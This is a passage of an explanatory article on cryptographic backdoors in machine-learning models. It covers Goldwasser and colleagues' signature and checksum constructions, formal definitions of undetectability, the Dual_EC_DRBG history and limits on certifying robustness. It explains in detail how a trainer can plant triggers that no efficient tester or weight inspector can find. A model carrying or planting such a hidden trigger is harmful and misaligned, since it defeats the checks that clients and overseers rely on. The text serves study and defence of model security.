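# Cryptographic Keys, Signatures and One-Way Functions in Machine Learning Security

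## One-way functions, signatures and the untrusted trainer

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a mechanism planted in the model that changes its output when someone who knows a secret alters the input. Security researchers have published such backdoors since at least 2017, mostly through trial and error. One group hides a mechanism, another group's scanner finds it, and the next mechanism evades the scanner. In 2022 cryptographers brought proofs to the field. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) builds backdoors from digital signatures and lattice problems (hard questions about regular grids of points in many dimensions). It shows that any test that could find these backdoors, using only the access each proof allows, would also break the underlying cryptography. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the paper's four authors, told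 Quanta Magazine (*In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*) that the earlier heuristic work reminded him of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s, when people built working systems without a theory of why they worked. Defenders have since used the same tools to sign weights and to prove how a training run went. It remains unclear how much such proofs imply about the tests that engineers run on real models.

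### The bank and its supplier

Goldwasser and colleagues start with the example of a bank that wants a model to decide loan applications based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank hires an outside company, called Snoogle in the paper, to train it. The bank tests the model on past applications it had held back, finds it as accurate as promised and starts using it. Snoogle then quietly sells a "profile-cleaning" service. It tells a paying customer how to change a few bits of the application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the bank's model approves the loan.

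The bank checked the model on a random sample of applications, which gives a good estimate of how often the model errs on typical customers. Cleaned profiles are so rare among typical customers that the sample will practically never contain one.

A model like the bank's is a classifier, a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. In a neural network, the input passes through layers, each of which multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The architecture determines the number of layers and how they connect. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network's answers on a set of labelled examples match the labels as closely as it can make them.

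*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes this arrangement as a contract. The client sends the trainer an architecture and training data, and the trainer returns weights. The client accepts the weights if their accuracy on a validation set the trainer has never seen reaches an agreed threshold. Within this contract, a dishonest trainer may do anything, including altering the data, changing the training algorithm's settings or writing the weights by hand.

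How much the client can inspect depends on why it outsourced the training. A client without expertise may let the trainer choose the network and only test the finished model, but one that lacks only computing power can specify the architecture and training algorithm and then inspect the weights.

### Poisoning, adversarial examples and backdoors

People often confuse three attacks on models. In the first, data poisoning, the adversary corrupts part of the training set, say by relabelling some repaid loans as defaults, usually to make the model less accurate. In the MIT lecture notes *Backdoors in ML Models*, Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) define the attack by the fraction ε of examples that the adversary may change. Crude poisoning tends to be easy to detect. Gu and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker who poisoned 10 per cent of the data made the model misclassify a target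 class 99 per cent of the time, and they note that a validation set would have exposed the attack.

An attacker needs no access to training to look for an adversarial example, which is an input x′ within a small distance of a given input x that the finished model gets wrong. Honestly trained models have such inputs too, and geometry gives a reason to expect them. Suppose inputs are strings of n random bits and the classifier errs on 1 per cent of them. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues apply an inequality of Talagrand's to show that the share of inputs more than b bit-flips from the nearest error is at most e^(−b²/n) divided by 0.01. For n = 10,000 and b = 300, this bound is a little over 1 per cent, so almost 99 per cent of inputs lie within 300 flips of an error. The argument covers most inputs, not all, and it assumes the bits are independent, which is not true of real loan applications.

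Anyone with enough patience may find an adversarial example in an honest model, but only the holder of the backdoor key can use a well-made backdoor. The backdoor also works on every input, and it can exist in a model that would have had no adversarial examples if trained honestly. It can require smaller changes to the input as well. Goldwasser and colleagues need changes that grow as n^ε, for an ε as small as the trainer likes, whereas the geometric argument gives growth as √n. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial inputs to bugs in an honest model and describe backdoors as something a person put there deliberately.

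Poisoning and backdoors overlap because poisoning is a method that can produce a backdoor. Gu and colleagues planted theirs this way, by adding doctored examples to the training set.

### One-way functions, encryption and signatures

A one-way function is easy to compute and infeasible to invert on typical outputs. The usual candidate is multiplication of primes. Anyone can work out 7,919 × 7,927 = 62,773,913 with a pencil, but recovering the two primes from the product takes much longer. A computer can factor this product instantly. With primes of several hundred digits, multiplication is still instant, but nobody has published a way for ordinary computers to recover the factors in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so every theorem that relies on them is conditional, but practically all of cryptography already depends on the same assumption.

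Public-key encryption uses two keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. In a toy version of RSA, the recipient publishes the numbers 55 and 3. To send her the number 2, a stranger cubes it and takes the remainder on division by 55, which is 8. She raises 8 to the power 27, takes the remainder again, and gets 2 back. She calculated her private exponent, 27, from 3 and the factors of 55. At realistic sizes, an eavesdropper who cannot factor the public number has no known way to find the private exponent.

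A digital signature runs the other way round. The holder of 27 signs the message 8 by computing 8^27, whose remainder is 2. Anybody can cube 2, see that 8 comes out and accept the signature. In general a scheme consists of three algorithms:

- Gen takes a number n and produces a secret signing key sk and a public verification key vk.
- Sign takes sk and a message m and produces a signature σ.
- Verify takes vk, m and σ, and accepts or rejects.

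Cryptographers define the security requirement, unforgeability under chosen-message attack, as a game. The attacker receives vk and may request signatures on any messages. She wins if she then produces a signature that Verify accepts on a message the signer has not signed. In the strong version, which Goldwasser and colleagues use, she also wins by producing a new signature on a message the signer has already signed.

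An attacker can win this game against the toy scheme, however large its numbers are. An attacker who has collected the signature 2 on the message 8 and the signature 3 on the message 27 can multiply the signatures to get 6, which is a valid signature on 51 because 6³ = 216 leaves the remainder 51. Practical schemes hash the message before signing it, which destroys this multiplicative pattern. In the backdoor setting, the attacker who collects signatures corresponds to an observer who sees triggered inputs and hopes to learn to make new ones.

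Goldwasser also helped develop this definition. According to Quanta Magazine, she and two colleagues published the first signature scheme with a full security proof in 1988. Later work showed how to build signatures from any one-way function, so a backdoor that relies on signatures needs only the weakest assumption in the field, that one-way functions exist. Public-key encryption seems to need a stronger assumption, and no one knows how to build it from an arbitrary one-way function.

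### Negligible chances and indistinguishable distributions

The input n to Gen is the security parameter. It sets the length of the keys, and cryptographers express running times and probabilities as functions of it. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n. A probability is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it eventually stays below 1/p(n). The chance of guessing an n-bit key in one try, 2^(−n), is negligible. It stays below 1/n^10 from n = 59 onward, and below 1/n^100 from some larger n. A chance of 1/n² is not negligible, because an attacker can expect to succeed after about n² attempts, which an efficient attacker can make.

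These results describe what happens as n grows, but a particular model has a fixed size, which can matter when comparing backdoors with adversarial examples. One widely used signature format takes 512 bits. Writing such a signature into the 10,000-bit inputs above changes about as many bits as the 300 flips that lead to an ordinary mistake. Backdoors need noticeably fewer changes only on larger inputs, because the number they need grows more slowly with n.

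"Looks the same" has an exact meaning too. Take two distributions, P and Q, for each value of n, and an algorithm A that receives a sample and answers 0 or 1. The advantage of A is

|Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z comes from P] − Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z comes from Q]|.

P and Q are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient A has negligible advantage. They are statistically indistinguishable if that holds for every A, however long it runs. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + 2^(−100) are statistically indistinguishable for practical purposes, because telling them apart takes on the order of 2^200 tosses, and more computation doesn't reduce that number.

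The computational kind is weaker and much more surprising. Suppose a program stretches a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. It can produce at most 2^256 of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings, a tiny fraction, so a machine with unlimited time could tell its output from random bits almost without error by trying every seed. If the program is well designed, no efficient machine can do this noticeably better than by guessing. Most of the backdoors that cryptographers have proposed are hidden in this sense. The backdoored model differs from the honest one, but finding the difference would take too much computation.

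These proofs are reductions, which turn any successful distinguisher into an algorithm that forges signatures or solves the lattice problem. A sceptic who accepts the proof can still dispute the hardness assumption or question whether the definition gives the distinguisher everything a real inspector would have.

### Why the trainer wants an asymmetric lock

Gu and colleagues used triggers that anyone could copy. One of their networks read handwritten digits correctly until a small "x" appeared in the corner of the image. Another mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the sign carried a yellow Post-it note, but lost less than 1 per cent in accuracy on clean images. The client had no reason to suspect either network. However, anyone who notices the sticker can trigger the backdoor, sell the method to others, or photograph signs with stickers to show the client what is wrong.

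A signature scheme lets the trainer separate recognising a trigger from producing one. She builds the verification key into the model, which uses it to check whether an input carries a valid signature, and keeps the signing key secret. An inspector who reads every weight gets the verification key but not the signing key. He may well conclude that the model has a backdoor, but he cannot produce an input that triggers it, so he cannot demonstrate it to the client.

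The asymmetry comes from the choice of primitive, not from cryptography as such. Goldwasser and colleagues cite an earlier result by Klivans and Servedio, who implemented the decryption algorithm of a lattice-based encryption scheme as a depth-two network. Its weights contain the secret key, so anyone who reads the weights and understands the circuit also has the key.

This has commercial value for Snoogle because a customer who buys one cleaned profile, or a rival who buys fifty, should not be able to open a competing service. It also changes the bank's position after a leak, since knowing past triggered applications doesn't show how to make another.

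### Backdoors inside cryptosystems

Cryptographers had already studied a similar backdoor in their own products. In the 1990s, Adam Young and Moti Yung asked what the maker of a sealed encryption device could do to its users. They described devices that generate ordinary-looking keys while leaking the user's secret to the manufacturer through their normal output. Each device encrypts the leaked secret with the manufacturer's public key, which is the only manufacturer's key it contains. According to lecture slides from UConn, someone who breaks the device open may learn that it runs a different algorithm but still can't use the backdoor. Young and Yung called the mechanism a "secretly embedded trapdoor with universal protection" and the field kleptography. Goldwasser and colleagues name this work as a forerunner of their own.

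The other forerunner they name is Dual_EC_DRBG, a pseudorandom number generator. Such a program stretches a short random seed into the many random-looking bits that encryption needs. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) traced its history in *Dual EC*. The design came from the National Security Agency (NSA), and the American standards institute NIST published it as a standard in 2006.

The generator uses two fixed public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. It also keeps a secret number s. Adding P to itself s times gives sP. This is easy to compute, but recovering s from P and sP is infeasible, so the map from s to sP is a one-way function. At each step, the generator outputs most of the x-coordinate of sQ and takes the x-coordinate of sP as its next secret number.

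Suppose someone knows a number d with P = dQ. From one output, she can reconstruct the point sQ by trying at most 65,536 values for the 16 bits the generator drops. Multiplying by d gives dsQ = sP, whose x-coordinate is the next secret number. She can then compute everything the generator will produce, including other people's encryption keys. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented this attack publicly in August 2007.

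Some such d always exists, and the dispute was over whether anybody knew it. Inspecting Q could not settle this, because a designer who picks d first and computes Q from it gets a point with exactly the same distribution as one who draws Q at random. Outsiders did find faults by ordinary testing. Kristian Gjøsteen showed in March 2006 that the output was biased, but this was evidence of poor design and had no bearing on who knew d. In 2007 NIST told critics it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept the standard.

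Evidence about the process changed opinion. Don Johnson, who had presented the design at a NIST workshop, described Q in a 2004 email as in essence "the public key for some random private key". He added that the NSA had blocked a more transparent way of generating it. The email became public in 2014. In 2013, newspapers reported from leaked NSA documents that the agency had engineered the weakness, and Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make the generator a default.

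The attack was practical. Because the real d is not public, Bernstein and colleagues, working with others, substituted points for which they knew d and attacked common libraries for encrypted web traffic. On a 16-processor cluster, the attack took at most 0.04 minutes against one library and about three hours against another. NIST dropped the algorithm in its June 2015 revision of *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators* (Barker, Feldman and Witte, 2015).

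An attacker can also take over an existing backdoor by replacing its public value. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues (2016) examined router software from Juniper Networks, which disclosed in December 2015 that unknown attackers had altered its code. One change replaced Q, the public value in the existing generator, which was enough to let an eavesdropper decrypt traffic without the attackers having to build a backdoor themselves. If a model's weights include a verification key, anyone able to edit the weights could presumably take over the backdoor in the same way.

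### Primitives and their jobs in a model

| Primitive | What it provides | Job in a model |
|---|---|---|
| One-way function | Easy to compute, infeasible to invert on typical outputs | Supplies the assumption from which cryptographers build signatures |
| Digital signature | Anyone can check a string that only the key holder can make | A circuit beside the classifier changes the output when the input carries a valid signature |
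| Lattice problem (continuous learning with errors) | Random numbers with a hidden striped pattern that pass for ordinary ones | Disguises tampered initial weights; the direction of the stripes is the backdoor key |
| Public-key encryption | Anyone can encrypt, only the key holder can decrypt | A small network can carry out decryption, with the secret key in its weights |
| Hash function | A short fingerprint of a string, from which recovering the string is infeasible | Lets a model check for a trigger without containing it |
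| Obfuscation | A program that keeps its behaviour and hides how it works | Conceals the checking circuit from a reader of the model |

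## What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

A proof that nobody can detect a backdoor needs definitions of "backdoor" and "detection". Goldwasser and colleagues gave both definitions in 2022, and later papers mostly reuse them or change one part.

### Two algorithms and a key

Formally, a backdoor is a pair of efficient algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor takes the place of the training algorithm. It draws labelled examples from the client's data distribution D and returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key bk. The client receives h̃ and the trainer keeps bk. Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an altered input x′. If the classifier answers −1 or +1, the pair must satisfy

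‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

for every x in a set S of inputs that the backdoor covers. In the 2022 constructions, S contains every input.

The number γ limits how much Activate may change an input. The trainer can measure the change by, for example, the number of altered coordinates or the straight-line distance. In the bank example, Snoogle might be allowed to alter only the last digits of the requested amount. The definition means little unless γ is small, because a trainer who could rewrite the whole application would replace a bad one with a good one. For models that return a score between −1 and 1, Activate also takes a target, −1 or +1, and the resulting score must be within β of that target.

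The definition of a backdoor does not require it to be hidden. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that compares the last bits of its input with a stored password. This model meets the definition, but anyone who reads its code learns the password.

### The honest baseline

Undetectability is relative to an honest training procedure, which Goldwasser and colleagues call Train. The model that Train returns depends on the examples it draws and on random choices such as the initial weights, so Train defines a distribution over models, and Backdoor defines another. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution D, the two distributions over models are computationally indistinguishable.

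A model with an undetectable backdoor must be about as accurate as an honestly trained one, since otherwise measuring accuracy would tell them apart. Training must also involve some randomness. If Train always turned the same data into the same weights, a client with that data could rerun it and check whether the weights matched.

With a strange choice of Train, undetectability can be very easy to achieve. Suppose the client asked for a classifier with a signature-checking circuit attached, and the honest trainer generated a key pair and discarded the signing key. A dishonest trainer could do the same but keep the signing key. The two models would have identical distributions, so no examination of the weights could show whether the trainer had kept the key, which was also the problem in the dispute over Dual_EC_DRBG's constants.

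Published theorems use different baselines for an honest model. Kalavasis and colleagues take Train to be any training method followed by obfuscation. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) work with already-trained models, for which nobody can write down the distribution of honest weights. They instead use a reference distribution of functionally clean models, which do the intended task and contain no planted trigger.

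### What the tester may see

Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability for three levels of access. At the lowest, the tester learns only averages over the data distribution. Let q be a function that scores a model's answer against the true label, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that its average is the error rate. For a set Q of such functions and a tolerance ε, every q in Q must satisfy

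|E[q(h(X), Y)] − E[q(h̃(X), Y)]| ≤ ε,

where (X, Y) is a random labelled example, h comes from Train and h̃ comes from Backdoor. A bank that sees only its supplier's accuracy report has this kind of access.

A tester with query access submits inputs of her own choosing and sees the answers. Write A^h for a testing algorithm A that can query h. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if every efficient A satisfies

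|Pr[A^h = 1] − Pr[A^h̃ = 1]| ≤ negl(n),

where negl(n) stands for some negligible function of the security parameter. For white-box undetectability, A receives the complete description of the model, and the condition becomes

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ negl(n).

Vaikuntanathan and colleagues give the tester the training data as well.

A white-box guarantee also covers weaker forms of access, because someone who holds the weights can run the model to answer any query, and someone who can query the model can estimate any average by sampling. A guarantee against queries alone does not extend to white-box access. For example, no efficient query test can detect the signature backdoor, but someone who reads the weights may recognise the circuit that checks signatures.

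Choudhary and colleagues describe a game in which a challenger tosses a fair coin to decide whether to give a tester a clean model or a backdoored one, and the tester guesses which it is. A tester with advantage a in these formulas guesses correctly with probability (1 + a)/2, so an advantage of 0.1 means being right 55 per cent of the time.

Definitions differ on how small the advantage must be. The 2022 definitions require it to be negligible. Choudhary and colleagues require only that it tend to zero as the network grows, however slowly. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) sets the same requirement, but for testers with unlimited computing power. It uses the total variation distance between the two distributions, which equals the largest advantage any tester could have. An advantage that shrinks like 1/√n meets this weaker requirement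 but not the 2022 one. Such an advantage would hardly help a bank judge a single model, but a platform that hosted thousands of models from one supplier could pool the evidence. If the supplier had backdoored either all of them or none, a tester with advantage a would need roughly 1/a² models to tell which, or 10,000 models for an advantage of 0.01.

### A million clean tests

Suppose the bank tests the model on a million applications drawn at random from its usual customers, and the model handles every one correctly. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of a million correct answers would be (1 − p)^1,000,000. It falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3 in a million, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. The bank can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the model fails on at most about 3 in a million such applications.

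Now suppose triggered inputs make up a fraction 2^(−128) of the distribution, or about 3 in 10^39. The bank should expect about 3 × 10^(−33) of them in its sample, so it would get the same clean result with or without the backdoor. A larger sample would not help in practice. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so reducing it to 2^(−128) would take about 10^39 tests, or more than 10^22 years at a billion tests a second. The trainer can double the number of tests needed by making the trigger one bit longer.

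Triggered inputs can be this rare and still lie close to every ordinary input. The simplest construction in Goldwasser and colleagues' paper divides the input's coordinates into n groups and assigns each group one bit of a secret n-bit string. The backdoor activates when every group's parity (whether its number of non-negative entries is odd or even) matches its bit. For a randomly chosen secret, any given input matches with probability 2^(−n). But flipping one sign changes the parity of its group, so someone who knows the string can activate the backdoor by flipping at most n signs. With n = 128, the bank's million tests would almost certainly miss the backdoor, and Snoogle could activate it on any application by flipping at most 128 signs.

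### Non-replicable backdoors

An undetectable backdoor can still be easy to copy. If Activate adds the same vector to every input, anyone who sees one input before and after activation can subtract the original from the altered version to obtain the key. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore define non-replicability as a separate property.

Ordinary classifiers have adversarial examples of their own, and an attacker might find one without learning anything from triggered inputs. It is therefore too strict to require that no efficient attacker, after seeing some triggered inputs, can produce a new pair of nearby inputs that h̃ classifies differently. If an attacker could find such a pair unaided, no backdoor in that model would qualify. Kalavasis and colleagues state the requirement in this absolute form when they introduce the idea informally. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues' lecture notes have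 a simpler version, in which the attacker sees only the model, and it is too strict for the same reason.

The formal definition compares two attackers instead. The "real" attacker receives h̃ and can ask for the triggered version of any input she likes, choosing each request after seeing the earlier results. The "ideal" attacker receives only h̃. Each tries to output two inputs, x* and x̃*, that lie within γ of each other and get different answers from h̃. Let p_real and p_ideal be their chances of success. The backdoor is non-replicable if for every efficient real attacker there is an efficient ideal attacker with

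p_real − p_ideal ≤ negl(n).

The real attacker may not submit as x̃* any output she received from Activate. Requiring only that x* be new would not be enough, because she could request the triggered version of some input, pick an ordinary point near that triggered version, and submit the two as if she had found the pair herself.

The comparison is weak when anyone can easily find adversarial examples within γ. In that case p_ideal is already close to 1, so the condition holds automatically, even for the backdoor that adds a fixed vector. The definition therefore guarantees Snoogle's monopoly only where honest models are robust to changes of size γ.

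*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoned labels alone cannot give a trainer this kind of exclusive control. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as the attacker used can rerun the training and recover the rule that recognises triggers. The result does not address whether a defender can notice that a backdoor exists.

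### Certifying robustness

The bank might ask for a certificate that no small change to an application can flip the decision. Suppose the classifiers produced by Train have no adversarial examples within distance γ. Suppose also that a trainer has a backdoor that is undetectable with respect to Train and works on every input, with the same γ. Let C be any efficient procedure that examines a model and either certifies it as robust or declines.

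If C certifies Train's models with probability p, it must certify backdoored models with almost exactly the same probability, because otherwise C would distinguish the two. But in a backdoored model, every input has an adversarial example within γ. So C either regularly certifies models that are not robust at any input, or declines almost every model, including the robust ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues say this reasoning applies to every possible robust learning algorithm. That is true for certifiers that only query the model, provided one-way functions exist, because the signature backdoor works with every training procedure. For certifiers that read the weights, the argument needs a training procedure that both produces robust models and allows a white-box undetectable backdoor, and such procedures are harder to find.

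The 2022 white-box construction based on continuous learning with errors may not give the key holder an advantage over everyone else. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, who measure this advantage as "backdoor strength", the construction's strength is below one, so an outsider can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key holder can. The outsider's search must succeed about equally often on honest models, because otherwise it could be used to distinguish them from backdoored ones. This suggests that the honest models were not robust to begin with.

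The obfuscated baseline of Kalavasis and colleagues is a better candidate. A client could train a robust model and then obfuscate it, which leaves its behaviour almost unchanged. The paper's theorem gives a white-box undetectable backdoor if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. But the certifier would have to work on a deliberately obfuscated network, and few clients would expect to certify one.

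A statistically undetectable backdoor cannot give backdoored models adversarial examples everywhere while honest models have none, because a tester with unlimited time could search for every adversarial example and easily tell the two apart. In the construction of Bogdanov and colleagues, the honest models have the same weakness as the backdoored ones. Their adversarial examples are pairs of distinct inputs, often far apart, that the model maps to nearly the same output, which is the opposite of the usual kind. Bogdanov and colleagues say such backdoors make it impossible to certify robustness, but their honest models are not robust either. Under the paper's assumptions, however, nobody without a key can efficiently find an adversarial example.

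### Certificates that bound the model itself

A client can escape the argument with a proof about the particular weights it has received. Suppose a network computes a score f(x) and answers with its sign. Each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most some factor, which the client can calculate from the weights. Multiplying the factors gives a number L, called a Lipschitz bound, with

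|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

If f(x) = 0.8 and L = 4, no change to x smaller than 0.2 can bring the score to zero, so the answer stays the same within that distance. This holds regardless of who trained the model or what keys they kept.

Such a certifier never certifies a model wrongly, so by the argument above it must fail to certify almost every model from a training procedure that admits a white-box undetectable backdoor of the size in question. If Train reliably returns models whose computed bound rules out changes of size γ, no backdoor of size γ can be white-box undetectable with respect to Train, because computing the bound would expose it.

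The client has to calculate the bound itself for the whole network. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that their white-box backdoor works even when the trainer uses a certifiably robust method for the final layer. A guarantee for that layer covers only small changes to the features it receives, but the backdoor flips the sign of every feature at once.

Bounds of this kind are often too loose to use. If each of twenty layers stretches distances by at most a factor of 2, L is about a million and the safe distance in the example drops below a millionth, even if the network never stretches any real pair of inputs that far. Trainers can keep the factors small, though this restricts what the network can compute. Bogdanov and colleagues cite several papers that do this, some with better models as a result. Randomised smoothing avoids the calculation by averaging the model's answers over noisy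 copies of the input, but its guarantee applies to the average instead of the original model.

A Lipschitz bound also does not prevent the other kind of adversarial example, in which two very different inputs get almost the same output, because it only limits how far apart the outputs for two similar inputs can be. Bogdanov and colleagues require every layer after the first to preserve distances within fixed limits, and they plant their backdoor in the first layer, which compresses the input.

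## Backdoors that check a digital signature

The black-box construction of Goldwasser and colleagues leaves the client's classifier unchanged and adds a small circuit beside it. The circuit checks every input for a secret pattern and overrides the classifier if it finds it. Snoogle can therefore backdoor a model that somebody else trained, without seeing the training data. The paper gives two versions of the circuit, the first using a simple checksum and the second a digital signature.

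### The parity checksum

Each coordinate has a sign bit, which is 1 if the coordinate is zero or positive and 0 if it is negative. The coordinates are divided into n groups, and a group's parity is 1 if an odd number of its sign bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The checksum passes if every group's parity equals that group's secret bit. The trainer also picks one coordinate, x_out, to encode the output she wants. If the checksum passes, the network outputs the sign bit of x_out. Otherwise, it outputs what the original classifier would.

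Take an input with 12 coordinates in three groups, where x_out is the last coordinate.

| Group | Values | Sign bits | Parity | Secret bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, −1, 2, 5 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −2, −4, 1, −3 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 6, 2, −5, −1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

Groups 2 and 3 do not match, so the network outputs the original classifier's answer. If the holder of the secret wants the answer 1, she changes the last coordinate from −1 to 1, which sets x_out and corrects the parity of group 3. Then she changes −2 to 2 in group 2. All three parities now match, and the network outputs 1. If she wants the answer 0, she leaves the last coordinate alone and corrects group 3 by changing its 2 to −2.

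She needs at most n + 1 sign changes, one to set x_out and up to one more in each group. Every coordinate keeps its absolute value, and she can keep the change to the input small by flipping the coordinate nearest zero in each group.

A random secret matches a given input with probability 2^(−n). In the toy case this is one in eight, so the bank would soon notice. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest an n of about 2,048, for inputs with many more coordinates than that. For any data distribution, the share of inputs that trigger the backdoor, averaged over secrets, is also 2^(−n). A particular secret could match a larger share, but the probability that the share exceeds 2^(−n/2) is at most 2^(−n/2).

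A network can compute all this with perceptrons, units that output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold. A perceptron with two binary inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 2 computes AND. Lowering the threshold to 1 gives OR, and a single input with weight −1 and threshold 0 gives NOT. These gates are enough to build any Boolean circuit, including the parities and the switch at the end.

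The checksum already hides the backdoor from queries without any cryptographic assumption. Until a query matches the secret, the backdoored classifier gives the same answers as the original, so the tester learns only that those queries did not match. After q queries, her advantage is at most q/2^n, regardless of her computing power. With n = 128 and a trillion queries, this bound is about 3 in 10^27.

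But the checksum gives no protection against anyone who reads the weights, because the secret bits are part of the circuit. It also fails against someone who knows the groups and sees one triggered input, because the parities of that input are the secret bits. Snoogle's first customer could therefore sell the same service to others. Digital signatures solve this second problem, even when the observer has read every weight.

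### Replacing the checksum with a signature

Treat the input as a string of bits and split it into three parts, x = (w, y, σ). The part σ has n bits, the length of a signature, y is a single bit, and w is everything else. In an ordinary loan application the y and σ positions hold ordinary data, such as the last digits of various amounts. The trainer generates a signing key sk and a verification key vk, and builds vk into the model. If h is the original model, with scores between −1 and 1, the backdoored model is

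h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts,

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The signing key is the backdoor key. To activate the backdoor, the key's holder leaves w unchanged, sets y to 0 for a score of +1 or to 1 for a score of −1, signs the message (w, y), and writes the signature into the σ positions. The input then receives the chosen score.

The signature covers w and y, so it is valid for only one application and one answer. If a customer copies his signature into his neighbour's application, it does not trigger the backdoor, because the neighbour's w is different and Verify rejects the signature. Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had earlier used signatures for the opposite purpose, to protect a classifier's inputs against tampering.

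### Why queries cannot find it

The models h and h̃ give different answers only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who can tell them apart with advantage a must therefore submit such an input with probability at least a, because both models give her identical answers until she does.

A forger can therefore use the tester. He receives vk, builds h̃ himself, lets her query it, and runs Verify on each query. If one passes, he has a valid signature that the key holder never made. He succeeds with probability at least a, so a must be negligible if the scheme is secure.

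The proof needs only a weak form of unforgeability, in which nobody can forge a signature from the verification key vk alone, because the forger never asks for any signatures. Since the forger has vk throughout, the result also holds beyond query access. Even someone with the complete description of h̃ cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from h.

### Why triggered inputs cannot be copied

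Non-replicability compares a real attacker, who has the model and can obtain triggered inputs of her choice, with an ideal attacker, who has only the model. The proof shows how an ideal attacker can do almost as well as any given real one.

The ideal attacker generates his own key pair, sk′ and vk′, and replaces vk with vk′ in his copy of the model. He then runs the real attacker's algorithm on the altered model. Whenever the algorithm queries for a triggered input, he makes one with sk′. The algorithm behaves as it would in the real setting, because the new keys come from the same distribution as the old ones. It outputs two nearby inputs that get different answers. If neither contains a valid signature, those answers come from h, and the original model gives them too. He has then found a pair without Snoogle's help.

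The remaining possibility is that the pair contains a valid signature that the algorithm did not receive. The algorithm would then have forged a signature after seeing signatures on messages it chose, which a secure scheme rules out except with negligible probability. The proof needs strong unforgeability here because ordinary unforgeability allows a second valid signature on an already signed message, and that would count as a new triggered input. In ECDSA, a common scheme, anyone can make such a signature from a valid signature (r, s) by negating s. The commercial damage would be slight, since the copy would still be the same customer's application with the same answer.

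The definition as printed has a loophole. It forbids the attacker from submitting a triggered input she was given as the second member of her pair, but not as the first. She can request one triggered input, submit it first and its original second, and win without learning anything. The proof works if the ban covers both positions, which is evidently what Goldwasser and colleagues intended.

### How much of the input changes

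Ed25519, a widely used scheme, has 512-bit signatures. Activating the backdoor changes at most those 512 bits and the answer bit, for a total of 513 coordinates. On binary inputs, each changed coordinate adds 1 to the squared Euclidean distance, so the input moves by at most √513, or about 22.6. About half the bits will usually already match the signature, so a typical activation changes about 256 coordinates and moves the input by about 16.

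In an image, the same number of changes can be invisible. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built the backdoor beside image classifiers and hid each signature in the lowest bits of the pixel values. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values between 0 and 255, and changing a lowest bit moves a value by 1. If the values are rescaled to between 0 and 1, an Ed25519 signature moves the image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.09. Signatures in Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, are 2,420 bytes (19,360 bits) long. They do not fit into a CIFAR-10 picture at one bit per value, so Ngo and colleagues tried them only on larger ImageNet photographs.

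The classifier, a ResNet-18, correctly labelled 92.26 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 test images. The backdoored system scored 92.29 per cent on images with a signature in the wrong place and 0.80 per cent on images with the signature in the right place. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 80.11 to 1.03 per cent. A single wrong pixel was enough to stop the trigger from working.

The experiment also shows how an implementation can lose the non-replicability that the theorem guarantees. As Ngo and colleagues describe the attack, the attacker signs a message made up of a text of their choosing and the image's true label, then embeds the message and signature in the image. The signature does not cover the rest of the image, so anyone who copies all the lowest bits from one triggered image into another also copies a valid message and signature, which activates the backdoor. Ngo and colleagues claim non-replicability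 by citing the 2022 proof, but that proof depends on signing w, everything outside the trigger.

Running time was another weakness. With Dilithium2 and the ResNet-18, extracting the hidden message and signature took up to 25.8 times as long as the classification itself. Ngo and colleagues measured this on triggered images, but the program must extract and check the bits of any image to determine whether they are valid, so ordinary images should be delayed too. The definition of black-box undetectability covers only the model's answers, not how long they take, so a bank that timed them could notice the circuit without forging a signature.

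### What a reader of the weights learns

Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the verifier from someone who inspects the model. A client who specified the architecture would see units he did not ask for. If Snoogle chose the architecture, the client would need to recognise the verifier's circuit, but nothing in the construction makes this hard. He could then read off the verification key vk and find which positions hold the signature and the answer bit.

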